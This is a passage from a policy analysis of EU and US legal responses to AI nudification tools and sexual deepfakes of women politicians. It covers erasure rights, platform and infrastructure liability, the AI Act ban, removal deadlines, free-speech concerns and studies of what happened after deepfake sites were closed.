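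Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a victim can ask the operator to erase her data "without undue delay". The operator normally has one month to tell her what it has done, or up to three in complicated cases. The GDPR therefore sets some time limits, but a month is a long time for a fake nude to remain online. If the operator refuses, she can complain to a data protection authority or sue for removal and compensation. The authority can fine the operator up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

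If operators based outside the EU offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, Article 27 also generally requires them to appoint a representative in the EU whom victims and authorities can contact. In practice an anonymous operator can ignore this, because an authority would have to find the operator before it could impose a fine for having no representative.

Shultz and colleagues therefore describe the problem as one of "proper enforcement", not of the GDPR itself. This is only partly convincing. More inspectors would help with operators whom an authority can identify, and authorities can already open investigations without a complaint. But the brief also criticises the right to erasure for working for only one person and one web address at a time. A larger budget would not change that, because the law treats erasure as an individual right. The GDPR also exempts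 purely personal or household activity, so it does not cover a man who keeps his fakes to himself.

### Too late for the woman who never finds the image

The main objection to all these remedies is that they begin after the harm and rely on the victim to discover it. The Parliament Magazine's *How sexually explicit deepfakes undermine democracy and women’s role in the EU* cites an expert who says many victims do not know that manipulated images of them are circulating. An MEP who looks for such images has to search pornographic websites for her own name, then complain to operators who may enjoy her distress.

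The 48-hour removal deadline starts when the image is reported, so it doesn't shorten the time a fake is online before the victim finds it. Quick removal is therefore far more valuable to victims who find the image early. Suppose someone posts a fake on 1 June and the woman finds and reports it on 1 September. It will have been online for 94 days if the host takes the full 48 hours and 106 days if the host takes two weeks, so the deadline cuts the total by about a tenth. If she finds and reports it after one day, the totals are 3 days and 15 days, and the deadline cuts the time by four fifths.

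Defenders can answer that victims need not do all the searching. Anyone who finds an image can send a notice under the DSA, including a colleague, a party office or a researcher. The 2024 directive calls for police and prosecutors to investigate on their own initiative where they have reasonable grounds, although national complaint rules may limit this. Outside help may already have worked in 2024, when much of the imagery of members of Congress disappeared soon after the American Sunlight Project alerted their offices. A parliament could pay for regular searches and send notices for its members. Most women outside politics have no institution to do this for them, so they would have to rely on trusted flaggers and publicly funded helplines.

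Prosecution can also prevent harm, if potential offenders expect to be caught. Shultz's July audit did not find lower exposure in countries with deepfake laws, but its comparison was too weak to rule out deterrence. The defenders still lack evidence of regular convictions in cases like those of the MEPs, where the offender is a stranger. Until they have it, their case is more persuasive for offenders who know their victims, or for platforms with legal departments, than for the small offshore sites that Agora searched.

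## The case for holding search engines, payment firms and hosts responsible

Shultz and colleagues at Agora want the EU to "move regulation upstream", towards the companies on which nudification sites depend. They don't expect regulators to catch the people behind these tools one at a time. The sites they searched for MEPs' names are small, and the operators are often anonymous or outside the EU. But a small site needs other companies to register its name, deliver its pages, process its payments and bring it visitors. Many of those companies have offices and assets in Europe, where regulators can enforce fines against them.

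### How small sites depend on large companies

Nudifiers have a large audience but modest revenue. ISD, a think tank that studies online harms, counted 181 websites where a visitor can upload a picture of a real person and get back a fake nude in *Mapping the ’Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). Together the sites had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, and the largest had 9 million. Alexios Mantzarlis and Santiago Lakatos reviewed 85 sites for Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. Their article, *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (2025), estimated that the whole business was worth up to $36 million a year. Businesses of this size rent most of the services they need.

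Sites that display finished images also rely on well-known companies. Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale examined 400 web addresses in February and March 2026 and found 88 sites with AI-made NCII, 38 of them dedicated to it. According to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026), they identified Cloudflare most often as the host of the dedicated sites. Google came up most often as the supplier of advertising and of security certificates, which browsers need for an encrypted connection. Proton Mail was the most common email provider.

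The finding about Cloudflare needs some care because the company can appear to host a site whose files are on another company's machines. Cloudflare is best known for a network that stands between a website and its visitors, where it speeds up delivery, absorbs attacks and hides the address of the server behind it. If Cloudflare dropped a customer whose files are stored elsewhere, the images would still exist. But Cloudflare has to know where it fetches the pages from, so it can help an investigator find the real host.

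The DSA's strongest duties do not apply to most of this supply chain. Only platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess and reduce systemic risks. Article 34 lists gender-based violence and effects on civic discourse among those risks, and Shultz and colleagues argue that abuse aimed at senior women politicians fits both. Google Search and Facebook have this duty, but domain registrars and Cloudflare's network do not, however many sites they serve. The DSA does not regulate card payments.

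### The test on the first day of the ban

On 2 December 2026, the day the EU ban on nudification tools began to apply, Agora and Indicator published a test of the ten most visited nudification websites. Agora's version is *Still up and running*, and Indicator's is *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026). Nine of the ten sites opened in Germany and Italy that morning. The web traffic company Similarweb estimated that they had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, about one in six of them (6.3 million) from the EU.

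Mantzarlis and Shultz gave all ten sites a photorealistic, AI-generated picture of a person, to avoid undressing a real person without consent. No site rejected the picture because of its content. Eight started undressing it without payment, and six returned a nude for free. A press release about the same analysis from Lena Schilling's party (Grüne, 2026) puts the number of free nudes at five. The difference is unexplained in both versions, but it has little effect on the overall finding.

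According to Grüne, nine of the ten sites mention consent only in their terms of use, usually with a box for the user to tick. The press release also lists the mainstream services behind them:

| Service | Supplier | Sites out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery and protection of the site | Cloudflare | 10 |
| Login with an existing account | Google | 8 |
| Payment | Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay or Revolut | At least 5 |

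At least two sites sent the uploaded photographs to a model they labelled as an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba would not need to have any dealings with these sites.

The test shows that nine large operators had not left the EU market by the deadline, and that none of the ten had a filter that stopped a realistic picture of a person. It is weaker evidence that a site broke the ban on 2 December, because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the test picture doesn't exist. A site that checked uploads against photographs of politicians, for example, would have let this picture through. Nothing suggests that any of the ten does so, but an authority would have to prove that a site had no such check before fining it. Mantzarlis and Shultz conclude that regulators need either a full view of how the sites process uploads or legal protection for tests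 with real photographs donated for the purpose.

It is also unclear when the uploads were made. The two authors tested ten sites, but only nine were accessible from Germany and Italy on the morning of the ban, so they presumably tested at least one earlier or from another country. If they made most of the uploads in November, the results describe the sites just before the ban applied.

The test is more useful as a baseline than as a measure of enforcement. Repeating it in the spring with the same ten sites, and any that have replaced them at the top, would show whether the results had changed. Traffic is also worth tracking. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reported that ten leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025. The figure of 38 million a year later suggests rapid growth, though the two lists may not contain the same sites.

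### Removing seized domains from search results

Agora's most specific recommendation is automatic de-indexing, in which search engines remove every result from a domain once authorities have seized it. The evidence comes from CFAKE, a large host of sexual deepfakes that authorities seized in June 2026. When Shultz searched for national legislators in July, more than a month after the seizure, Google still returned 47 records from CFAKE. Shultz and colleagues reported in October that their late September search, more than three months after the seizure, still returned CFAKE results for ten MEPs.

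The July search, which Shultz calls a "controlled test", had no control group, but it hardly needed one to show that the listings remained after the site was gone. The two results cannot show how quickly such listings disappear, because one counts records for national legislators and the other counts MEPs. Searching for the original 47 records again would show this.

Shultz also wrote in the September audit that New York prosecutors had ended the exposure of 19 legislators by seizing eight domains. But the search for MEPs still returned listings from domains those prosecutors had seized, so a seizure alone does not end exposure as Agora counts it.

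Part of the explanation is probably that a search engine usually drops a dead page after its crawler, the program that visits websites, has returned and found it missing. The crawler may rarely visit an obscure site. Google also lets people ask for fake explicit images of themselves to be removed from its results, but a woman has to find the images first. Google does not appear to have replied publicly to either of the CFAKE findings by early December.

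The Commission could use the DSA to enforce this recommendation, at least against the largest search engines. It might argue that Google fails to reduce a known risk to women in politics if it leaves a seized deepfake site in its results for months. Such a case would end in a decision or commitment that binds only one company. A general rule would need new legislation, and someone would have to keep a list of seized domains, including those seized by American prosecutors, and send it to the search engines.

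De-indexing removed domains would help the MEPs only slightly. Of the 26 with listings from removed domains, all but nine also had listings with missing content, so even perfect de-indexing would take at most nine of the 50 MEPs out of Agora's count. It would also remove no images, because the seized sites are already offline. But it would stop a search for an MEP's name from leading to a pornographic site that no longer exists, which is worthwhile, especially as it requires so little of a search engine.

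De-indexing working nudifiers would matter more. In November 2025 Internet Matters, a British organisation for children's online safety, tried three obvious search phrases on Google, Bing and Yahoo and found that the tools were still widely available. ISD found that unpaid search results supplied 25% of visits to the ten largest sites, while 52.4% came from people going directly to the site and 16.1% from links on other websites. If search engines removed all ten, the sites would immediately lose at most a quarter of their visits, and some of those visitors would find another way in. The sites could lose more over time, because many people who now go directly to a site may have first found it through a search.

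### Duties for app stores, payment firms, hosts and registrars

Shultz and colleagues also want due-diligence duties for the companies that keep nudifiers running. Each company would have to check who its customers are and what they sell, and act on warning signs without waiting for a court order. How much this could achieve depends on the kind of company.

App stores are the easiest case, because they already approve each app before they offer it. According to the European Commission, they are often the main way users get nudification apps. Google Play and Apple's App Store are large enough to have the DSA's risk duties, so the Commission can question them under existing law. In its information requests of 2 December, it asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and how they stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. AlgorithmWatch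 has run a public form for reporting nudification tools since 2025 and passes the reports to platforms and app stores. Some apps disappeared, but some of those soon came back, and the companies often did not reply.

Payment firms can cut off an operator's income. A man who wants a single picture could still get one, since six of the ten sites in the December test gave one away, and Köver reports that an email address is enough to get the first few. But paying customers fund those free pictures, so without them the operator would have to find another source of money or shut down. The DSA does not cover payment services, so requiring payment firms to act would take a new law.

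A host can delete a site's files, and a registrar can disable its domain name. The DSA applies to both, but mainly after someone has complained. A registrar can only disable the whole domain because it cannot remove a single image, but this matters little when the site's only purpose is to create fake nude images of people.

Shultz and colleagues suggest imposing these duties through the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU law on consumer protection. That law fits app stores reasonably well, since they sell subscriptions to consumers, but it fits victims badly, because the consumer is the man who pays to see a woman undressed, not the woman whose portrait was uploaded. Legislators could still write supply-chain duties into a consumer law, but amending the DSA would be more natural, because it already regulates intermediaries for the benefit of people who are not their customers.

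Agora wants the ban to also cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. A gateway page might do no more than link to an AI system, so the Commission could not bring it under the ban through guidelines, and the Parliament and the Council would have to change the AI Act again.

### Liability for failing to prevent abuse

Agora's proposal for "failure to prevent" liability comes from British law on corporate crime. Britain introduced this kind of liability for bribery in 2010 and later extended it to tax evasion and fraud. A company commits an offence if someone who works for it or on its behalf commits the crime for the company's benefit, unless the company had proper procedures to prevent this. The prosecutor does not have to show that any director knew about the crime.

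At present, a payment firm can say that it did not know a merchant was selling nudifiers. Under a failure-to-prevent rule, it would have to show that it had checked the merchant and followed up reports. A firm that did both and was still deceived would have a defence.

The British model would need a substantial change, however, because it makes companies responsible for employees, agents and others who provide services for them. Cloudflare and Visa instead provide services to the nudifier site, or to the site's bank, so a law that copied the British wording would probably not cover either company. Making companies liable for what their customers do is a much bigger step, because a large infrastructure company has millions of customers and cannot inspect them all.

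One way to limit the duty would be to start it only when an authority or a recognised organisation reports a site. The company would be responsible for how it handled the report, but not for failing to find the site on its own. No existing EU law contains such an offence. The EU could add one by amending the 2024 directive on violence against women, and each member state would then have to write it into its own criminal law.

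### Advertising and the call to investigate Meta

When a large company runs a nudifier's advertisements, it takes money to bring the nudifier customers. Indicator found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudification tools on Facebook and Instagram in the weeks after 10 September 2025, which brought its total on Meta's platforms for that year to more than 25,000. *Don't Look at This Photograph*, by the network analysis company Graphika, identified four separate networks of Facebook pages that ran such advertisements between August 2025 and March 2026. When Meta removes one page, the operator can still advertise through the others in the network.

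These counts do not measure how many people saw or clicked on the advertisements. ISD attributes 2.7% of visits to the ten largest sites to display advertising and 3.6% to social media. If the same shares held for the 38 million visits in October 2026, advertising would have brought about a million visits and social media about 1.4 million. Stopping the advertisements would leave most of the traffic in place, though it might do more to keep away people who had never heard of such tools.

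AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* acknowledges that Meta blocks searches for some obvious terms and is suing one provider that advertised on its platforms. But the advertisements continued, and in December 2026 Mantzarlis and Shultz again found some on Meta for the platform behind one of their ten sites. AlgorithmWatch also complains that researchers must accept burdensome rules to use Meta's official data tool, and that some of those rules make it harder to report their findings.

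The 81 MEPs who wrote to the Commission in November wanted it to pursue Meta over these advertisements, but so far the Commission has only asked the company for information. It would not need a new law to bring a case, because the DSA's full risk duties already apply to Meta, and it would not have to trace anyone offshore. It would have to show that Meta's measures against the advertisements were inadequate, and two years of repeated findings on the same platforms would be relevant evidence.

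Article 26 of the DSA requires all but the smallest online platforms to tell users on whose behalf an advertisement appears. Shultz and colleagues read it too narrowly when they point to another gap in the rules, writing that only very large platforms have to disclose who is behind an advertised nudifier. Only the largest platforms must also keep a searchable public archive of advertisements, under Article 39. On a mid-sized platform, a person who sees an advertisement for a nudifier should therefore learn who placed it, but a researcher who wants to count such advertisements has no archive to search.

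### Acting before a victim complains

Agora's last group of recommendations would reduce the work victims have to do. Agora says regulators should open cases on their own initiative, victims should be able to seek redress together more easily, and governments should judge success by prevention instead of takedowns.

Most of the powers for the first of these already exist under the AI Act, the GDPR and the DSA, but there are too few staff to use them, and Austria is missing an enforcement authority.

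EU law on collective redress lets approved organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers, which raises the same difficulty as the Digital Fairness Act. Article 80 of the GDPR is more promising because it lets a person have a non-profit organisation complain on her behalf. The MEPs on a single gateway site could all authorise the same organisation, so they would not each have to bring a separate case. AlgorithmWatch wants legislators to examine whether victims should also receive compensation when a platform is too slow to remove an image.

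Measuring prevention is sensible but difficult. The number of takedowns rises both when companies work harder and when there is more abuse, so a record number may not be a sign of progress. As a simple alternative, an authority could repeat the December test every month on the most popular sites and publish how many still return a nude image.

### Should infrastructure companies judge content?

Cloudflare has long resisted the role that Agora proposes for companies like it. In a 2022 blog post, its executives compared its security services to a telephone line, which the telephone company doesn't cut off because a customer says awful things. They worried that dropping one site under public pressure would soon bring demands to drop others, including lawful ones. Days later Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for harassment, citing an immediate threat to human life. The company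 thus accepts exceptions but wants them to be rare.

Some people object even when public authorities make the decision. In January 2026 Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed a law that would have implemented the DSA there and allowed the blocking of illegal content. Poland Insight's *Deepfakes, Disinformation, and Hate Speech* reports that he warned of censorship, while the government replied that amendments had already strengthened judicial oversight. The dispute was about illegal content in general, but requiring registrars to disable nudifiers would raise the same question of who checks the decision.

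The problem is more serious the more a company has to decide for itself. If an authority has already seized a domain, the company has nothing to decide. It also needs little judgement to recognise a site whose home page invites visitors to undress anyone in a photograph. Sites with mixed content are the hard cases. Morgan, Farid and Nightingale found AI-made NCII on 88 sites, 50 of which were not dedicated to it. If a registrar or delivery network cut off those 50, it would also take down their other content. For such sites, notifying the host about particular images is better, and duties on infrastructure companies should be limited to dedicated sites.

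Some of the companies have already made the judgement that opponents of liability say they should not have to make. When Wired asked Google in July 2025 about nudifiers that used its login service, Google said that some of the sites broke its terms and that it was taking action. Seventeen months later, eight of the ten most visited sites still offered a Google login.

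## The case for keeping the rules narrow

Critics who want narrower rules accept that nudifiers cause harm. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital-rights network EDRi, Amnesty International, ARTICLE 19, Access Now and five other groups, calls the harms "real and severe". The groups still urged MEPs to reject the law that contained the ban on nudifiers, mainly because it also delayed and weakened other parts of the AI Act. They also thought the ban could affect developers, researchers and consenting adults who have nothing to do with abuse. In the United States, civil-liberties groups expect the 48-hour removal deadline to lead platforms to take down lawful posts too.

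### Open models and the people who modify them

AlgorithmWatch supported the ban but worried about its effect on open-source AI. Writing on its behalf in April, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued in *Addition to the AI Act* that no developer can be certain of stopping every user who tries to bypass a safeguard. They wanted companies to be liable if they lacked adequate safeguards, and third parties to be liable if they removed someone else's. They did not want developers who had taken reasonable precautions to be liable for a stranger's misuse.

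The distinction matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can't repair or recall the copies on other people's computers. If they were liable for everything strangers did with those copies, their only safe choice would be not to release the model. Köver describes the fear that free research would then suffer and that the few large corporations that already dominate the market would have it to themselves.

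This is not the usual industry complaint. Oliver Marsh, AlgorithmWatch's head of tech research, objects in EESC's *Non-consensual intimate image abuse is booming in Europe* that companies portray safeguards as a brake on technology and that many politicians believe them. AlgorithmWatch wants strict safeguards and regular tests of them. Legislators gave it much of what it asked for:

| AlgorithmWatch's request in April | Final law |
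|---|---|
| Spare systems with adequate safeguards | Yes, unless their purpose is to make the forbidden material |
| Hold whoever removes the safeguards liable | Yes, if they offer the modified system to others; less clear for private use |
| Consider extra protection for careful open-source developers | No exemption, but corrective measures must suit the way they release the system |
| Leave out pictures of people who do not exist | Yes |
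| Require consent for any AI content showing a real person, except art and satire | Only for intimate material |

It makes sense to put liability on whoever offers the modified system to the public. For example, an authority could act against the sites in the December test that named an Alibaba model, without first deciding whether Alibaba had done anything wrong.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the original developer's position less certain. Its recitals state that safeguards must take account of foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification", but they do not define "significant". An authority might measure it by the effort involved. Retraining a model becomes easier as software improves, so a model that was safe enough at release might fail the test two years later, when its developer could no longer recall it. If the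 authority instead measured how much someone had changed the model, the developer would face much less legal risk.

The Commission has addressed a similar question in its guidelines on general-purpose models. According to a summary by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, they explain when modifying or retraining a model may transfer a provider's obligations to someone else. But the guidelines interpret Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act, not the ban in Article 5, so developers can use them only as an analogy.

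Open release doesn't excuse carelessness. Developers choose their training data, and the recitals list data cleaning as a possible safeguard. A model trained on few nude pictures is a worse starting point for a nudifier, even for someone determined to modify it. It seems reasonable to judge open-source developers mainly by what they did before release, while they still had control, and the wording on corrective measures allows this. The final law therefore addresses most of AlgorithmWatch's concern, although a small developer still can't be sure in advance that an authority will read it this way.

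### What counts as a "reasonable and adequate" safeguard

The same uncertainty affects every general image generator that could produce sexual deepfakes. Such a generator is legal only if it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and the law sets no numerical threshold for them. If a chatbot refuses 99.9% of ten million requests to undress someone, it still produces 10,000 fake nudes. One authority might judge the chatbot by its refusal rate and another by the number of victims.

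EDRi and its co-signatories called the ban's concepts of intimacy and sexual content "potentially overbroad" and worried about its effects on sex workers, sexual-health information, security testing and content moderation. They accepted that the final text distinguishes nudifiers from general-purpose systems, but remained cautious about liability for the latter.

Part of this complaint is hard to reconcile with the text. The recitals list the intimate body parts and exclude pictures that don't show an identifiable person, as well as medical simulations made with the patient's explicit consent. EDRi also objects that the emphasis on body parts misses the real issue, which is consent. But the ban already uses consent to separate legal from illegal intimate material. Dropping the list of body parts would broaden the ban, possibly to bikini pictures made against a woman's will, which it doesn't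 cover now.

The concern about sex workers is more convincing. A woman may legally use AI to edit her own nude photographs, but the company behind a general image generator can't easily tell her from someone who stole them. If the legal standard is uncertain, the company's cheapest option is to refuse all nudity. Services for consenting adults need a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent, which may mean storing identity documents alongside nude pictures. A leak of those records could endanger a sex worker who keeps her real name secret.

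The rules also create a problem for security testers. The recitals protect red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a system's safeguards, under the ban on child sexual abuse material, but they give no such assurance for pictures of adults. A researcher who wanted to know whether a chatbot protects MEPs from sexual deepfakes could not safely test it with their portraits, because the ban forbids making such images without consent.

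Supporters of the wording can reply that open-ended standards are normal in technology law. The GDPR requires "appropriate" security measures without listing them. A list would soon be out of date, and companies could stop once they had done everything on it. But the comparison also helps the critics, because a breach of the GDPR's security rule carries a maximum fine of 2% of worldwide turnover for a large company, compared with 7% under the ban. Regulators have also been interpreting the GDPR since 2018.

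The complaint isn't new. heise online's *AI Act in practice* described how undefined terms in the AI Act's original prohibitions left operators unsure what they could still do. The Commission responded in 2025 with explanations and practical examples, announced in *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who negotiated the new ban, thinks it improves legal certainty. He told Euronews (2026) in May that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty until now". Before the ban, companies had to work out their duties from rules on data protection, image rights, privacy and platform liability, none of which specifically prohibited nudification.

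The timing of the Commission's guidelines is harder to defend. According to DLA Piper (2026), the Commission published its guidelines on the AI Act's transparency duties on 20 July, 13 days before those duties began. For the nudifier ban, which carries higher fines, it had only draft guidelines when the ban took effect.

### A ban added to a simplification law

EDRi also objects to how the ban became law. Article 112 of the AI Act already provides for an annual review of the list of prohibited practices. In EDRi's view, legislators should have used that review and consulted the affected communities instead of adding the ban to a package meant for technical simplification. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council introduced the ban in its negotiating position of March 2026, and it was not in the Commission's proposal of November 2025.

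At least one government that shared the aim had similar doubts. In *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a Council of the European Union collection of comments from member states, it wrote that the aim should not delay the package. It also planned to look closely at what the Council's lawyers concluded about including the ban.

The procedural objection has some merit, since a proper consultation might have addressed the position of testers and sex workers. But the annual review would not itself have banned anything, because the Commission would still have had to propose a change to the AI Act, and the Parliament and the Council would have had to negotiate it. The package made a ban possible within a year of the Grok episode.

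Because the ban was part of a package, the Parliament's final vote in June does not reliably show which political groups opposed the ban. An MEP who followed EDRi's advice and voted no, or who abstained, might have been objecting to the delay of other safeguards rather than to the ban.

Support for a ban is easier to trace than opposition. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) reported that in January 57 MEPs, from the centre-right to the far left, called for a ban. Sumsub (2026), an identity-verification company, listed the EPP, the Socialists and Democrats, the Greens, Renew and The Left among their groups. The list includes none of the three groups to the right of the EPP, but their absence from one appeal is not evidence that they opposed a ban. Two of them, the Patriots and the ESN, have members among the 50 MEPs in Agora's study.

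### The 48-hour deadline and lawful posts

American civil-liberties groups focus on the removal of images. While Congress was debating the Take It Down Act, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and eleven other organisations, including the Authors Guild and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, sent the Senate a letter of concern. EFF agrees that Congress should protect victims, but wants it to enforce and improve existing laws instead.

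One of its objections is that the removal duty covers more material than the crime does. The act does not criminalize publishing an intimate image that shows a matter of public concern, but the removal duty has no such exception. Suppose a news site posts a real intimate picture that a senator sent to an intern. Even if publishing it is not a crime, the senator can demand its removal, and a platform that receives the request has two days to decide.

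The penalties also make it much safer for a platform to delete an image than to refuse a removal request. WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026) explains that the act protects platforms that remove an image in good faith, even if it later turns out to be lawful. Ignoring a valid request can cost up to $53,088. If a platform ignores 100 doubtful requests, only one of which is valid, and the regulator catches the mistake, the maximum penalty averages about $531 per request, probably far more than the platform earns from a typical post.

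OVR News, summarising an article on the technology site Techdirt, reports concern that the act itself has no appeal process and no penalty for false requests. Smaller services may find it particularly hard to check a claim in time. IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* expects the duty to apply to messaging and gaming platforms as well as social media, and says it is unclear how broadly the regulator will interpret "service".

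People with different political views share this concern. TechYes' *Take it down act notice removal social media deepfake* (2026) lists the libertarian Cato Institute among the critics. It also points out that some of Grok's sexualised images might not be explicit enough for the act to cover. A platform could therefore delete a lawful picture to be safe and leave up one that humiliates a woman. President Donald Trump gave critics another reason to worry in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself.

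An incident from the month before shows how such a mistake can happen. Someone used screens in a government building to play an AI-made video of the president kissing Elon Musk's feet. The social network Bluesky deleted a journalist's post of the video as non-consensual explicit material, then restored it because of its news value, the technology site 404 Media reported. The act was not yet law, so the moderators were applying Bluesky's own rules when they mistook political satire for sexual abuse.

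No well-documented case of a platform deleting political speech because of the act appears to have become public between May 2026, when the removal duty began, and early December. That is only mildly reassuring, because a user whose post disappears may not learn which rule the platform applied. According to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*, the FTC has promised to enforce the act "vigorously". Its complaint website is for people whose images a platform failed to remove, so it will not show how often platforms remove too much. Techdirt has suggested that platforms publish how many requests they receive, how many they comply with and how long removal takes. Figures on successful appeals would be even more useful for measuring excessive removal.

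Supporters of a deadline reply that most cases need little investigation, because a woman reports a realistic nude picture of herself and declares that she did not consent. They add that a platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, but it can't recall the copies people made of a fake nude while it decided. For ordinary sexual deepfakes, the risk of delay seems clearly worse than the risk of removing a post by mistake.

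The EU could also set a deadline without copying the weaknesses of the American law. The DSA already requires platforms to tell uploaders why a post was removed. All but the smallest platforms must also let uploaders challenge the removal and, after a warning, suspend people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices. A 48-hour deadline with these protections, and a fast appeal for posts about matters of public concern, would address much of the criticism of the American law.

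It is also possible to oppose a removal deadline and support a ban on tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology signed the letter to the Senate, and its European office wrote the brief that Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* builds on. The article explains that the DSA can deal with Grok as part of X but may not cover separate nudification apps, and suggests that the AI Act could partly complement the DSA.

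### Where political parody differs

The free-speech case is much stronger for political parody than for sexual deepfakes, and the EU ban mostly leaves parody alone. It excludes cartoonish and physically impossible bodies, so artists can still use AI to draw a caricature of a naked prime minister. It also doesn't apply to realistic fakes of a fully clothed minister in a ridiculous situation. For those, EU law relies on disclosure, as PubAffairs Bruxelles explains. A parody can still work with a label because the joke doesn't depend on anyone believing the picture.

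The consent requirement that AlgorithmWatch requested would have been riskier for political speech than the ban that legislators adopted. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted apps to get a real person's consent for any content showing them, except where artistic freedom or satire applied. Few politicians would consent to a picture that mocks them, so political humour would have depended on the exception. Apps would often have had to determine from a short request whether the user was joking.

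The hardest case is satire that is both sexual and realistic. An artist might use AI to make a photorealistic nude of a national leader to mock his vanity. The ban has no exception for such satire, even if the caption makes the joke obvious. In the recitals, the Parliament and the Council call the limit on free expression justified and "closely tailored", but the Court of Justice has not yet tested that claim.

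Artists do lose something without an exception for realistic sexual satire, because a drawing doesn't have the same effect as a photograph. But the exception would be very easy to abuse. A man who made a fake nude of a woman MEP could add a joke about her voting record and call it political comment. She would be just as exposed, and a regulator would have to decide whether the joke was good enough to qualify.

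## Does closing sites and tools reduce the abuse or move it elsewhere?

Proposals for regulators to shut down nudifiers, seize deepfake sites or cut off their suppliers rely on some users giving up. Many users want a free picture within seconds, and some won't bother if they first have to find a site that still works, pay in cryptocurrency or learn to run a model themselves. Sceptics predict that users will instead move to another site, a private chat group or a model on their own computer, which would make the abuse harder to see without reducing it.

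If users move elsewhere when a site closes, the sites that stay open should gain roughly as many users as the closed one lost, whereas if users give up, the total number of users should fall.

### After MrDeepFakes closed

Reddit's ban on its main deepfake forum in February 2018 led to the creation of MrDeepFakes, once the best-known deepfake site. MrDeepFakes opened just over a week after the ban, according to NYU Tandon's *Studying the online deepfake community*, and many of the forum's members moved there, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). When the site shut down in May 2025, after seven years, its operators said that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently, that they had lost data, and that they would not relaunch, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025).

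A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) treated the two events as a single shock. They measured what happened between November 2024 and September 2025 on three other forums: 4chan (an anonymous message board) and two whose names they withheld, called A and B here.

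They used a method called synthetic control. For each forum they took a section with many sexual deepfakes and compared it with a weighted mix of the forum's other pornographic sections. They chose the weights so that the mix followed the deepfake section closely before the shock. Afterwards, the mix served as an estimate of what would have happened without it:

gap in week t = posts in the deepfake section − (w₁ × posts in section 1 + w₂ × posts in section 2 + …)

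The weights w are never negative and add up to 1. To test whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section, as if the shock had been aimed at that section. On forum A, the deepfake section stood out more than any of the 26 others, which gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037.

| Forum and section | Average gap in posts per week | p-value |
|---|---|---|
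| A, deepfakes | +737 | 0.037 |
| B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 0.020 |
| B, "Fakes" | +17 | 0.54 |
| B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 0.17 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 0.10 |

The 4chan comparison covered only ten sections, so its p-value could not have been lower than 0.10. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86.1% asked for a sexual deepfake, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates. The number of new contributors also rose on A and B.

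Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity to other platforms. Posting did increase on those platforms, but migration probably explains only part of the rise. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts over seven years, or about 134 a week. Weekly posts on Forum A alone rose by more than five times that number. A post may not mean the same thing on both sites, and MrDeepFakes was probably busier at the end than at the start, but its users still seem unlikely to have produced the whole increase.

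A simpler explanation is that AI-made pornography was growing everywhere in 2025. The comparison sections contained ordinary pornography, so they could not show how much deepfakes would have grown without the shock. On forum A, the increase began in mid-March, more than a month before the vote. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to a British compliance deadline that month, but the growth could have begun without either. On forum B, the "AI-generated" label also covers pictures of people who don't exist.

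The study therefore can't show how much abuse there would have been if MrDeepFakes had stayed open. It is evidence against the idea that the closure of one large site, with a criminal law on the way, would soon reduce public sharing elsewhere. It doesn't test the 48-hour removal deadline, because the data end almost eight months before that deadline began to apply.

Other closures have produced similar results. After internet companies cut off the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in 2022, its users moved to channels on the messaging service Telegram. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) found that in early October and November 2022, the forum and those channels together carried more messages than the forum had before the disruption. But the members of such a forum know one another and have a reason to regroup, unlike a man who visits a nudification site once.

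### The seizures of 2026

In June 2026, American authorities seized the two domains of CFAKE, the first such seizure under the Take It Down Act. The sites had published hundreds of thousands of fake pornographic images and videos of women, including legislators and heads of state. According to *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey), Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared evidence with France, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice and seized cryptocurrency.

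Agora's counts of leftover Google listings are the only published measurements of what followed CFAKE's closure, and they show how slowly a search engine removes a closed site from its results. No study appears to have tracked whether CFAKE's contributors posted elsewhere or whether copies of its images reappeared. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz writes that deleted images turn up again "within hours", but gives no data on how often this happens.

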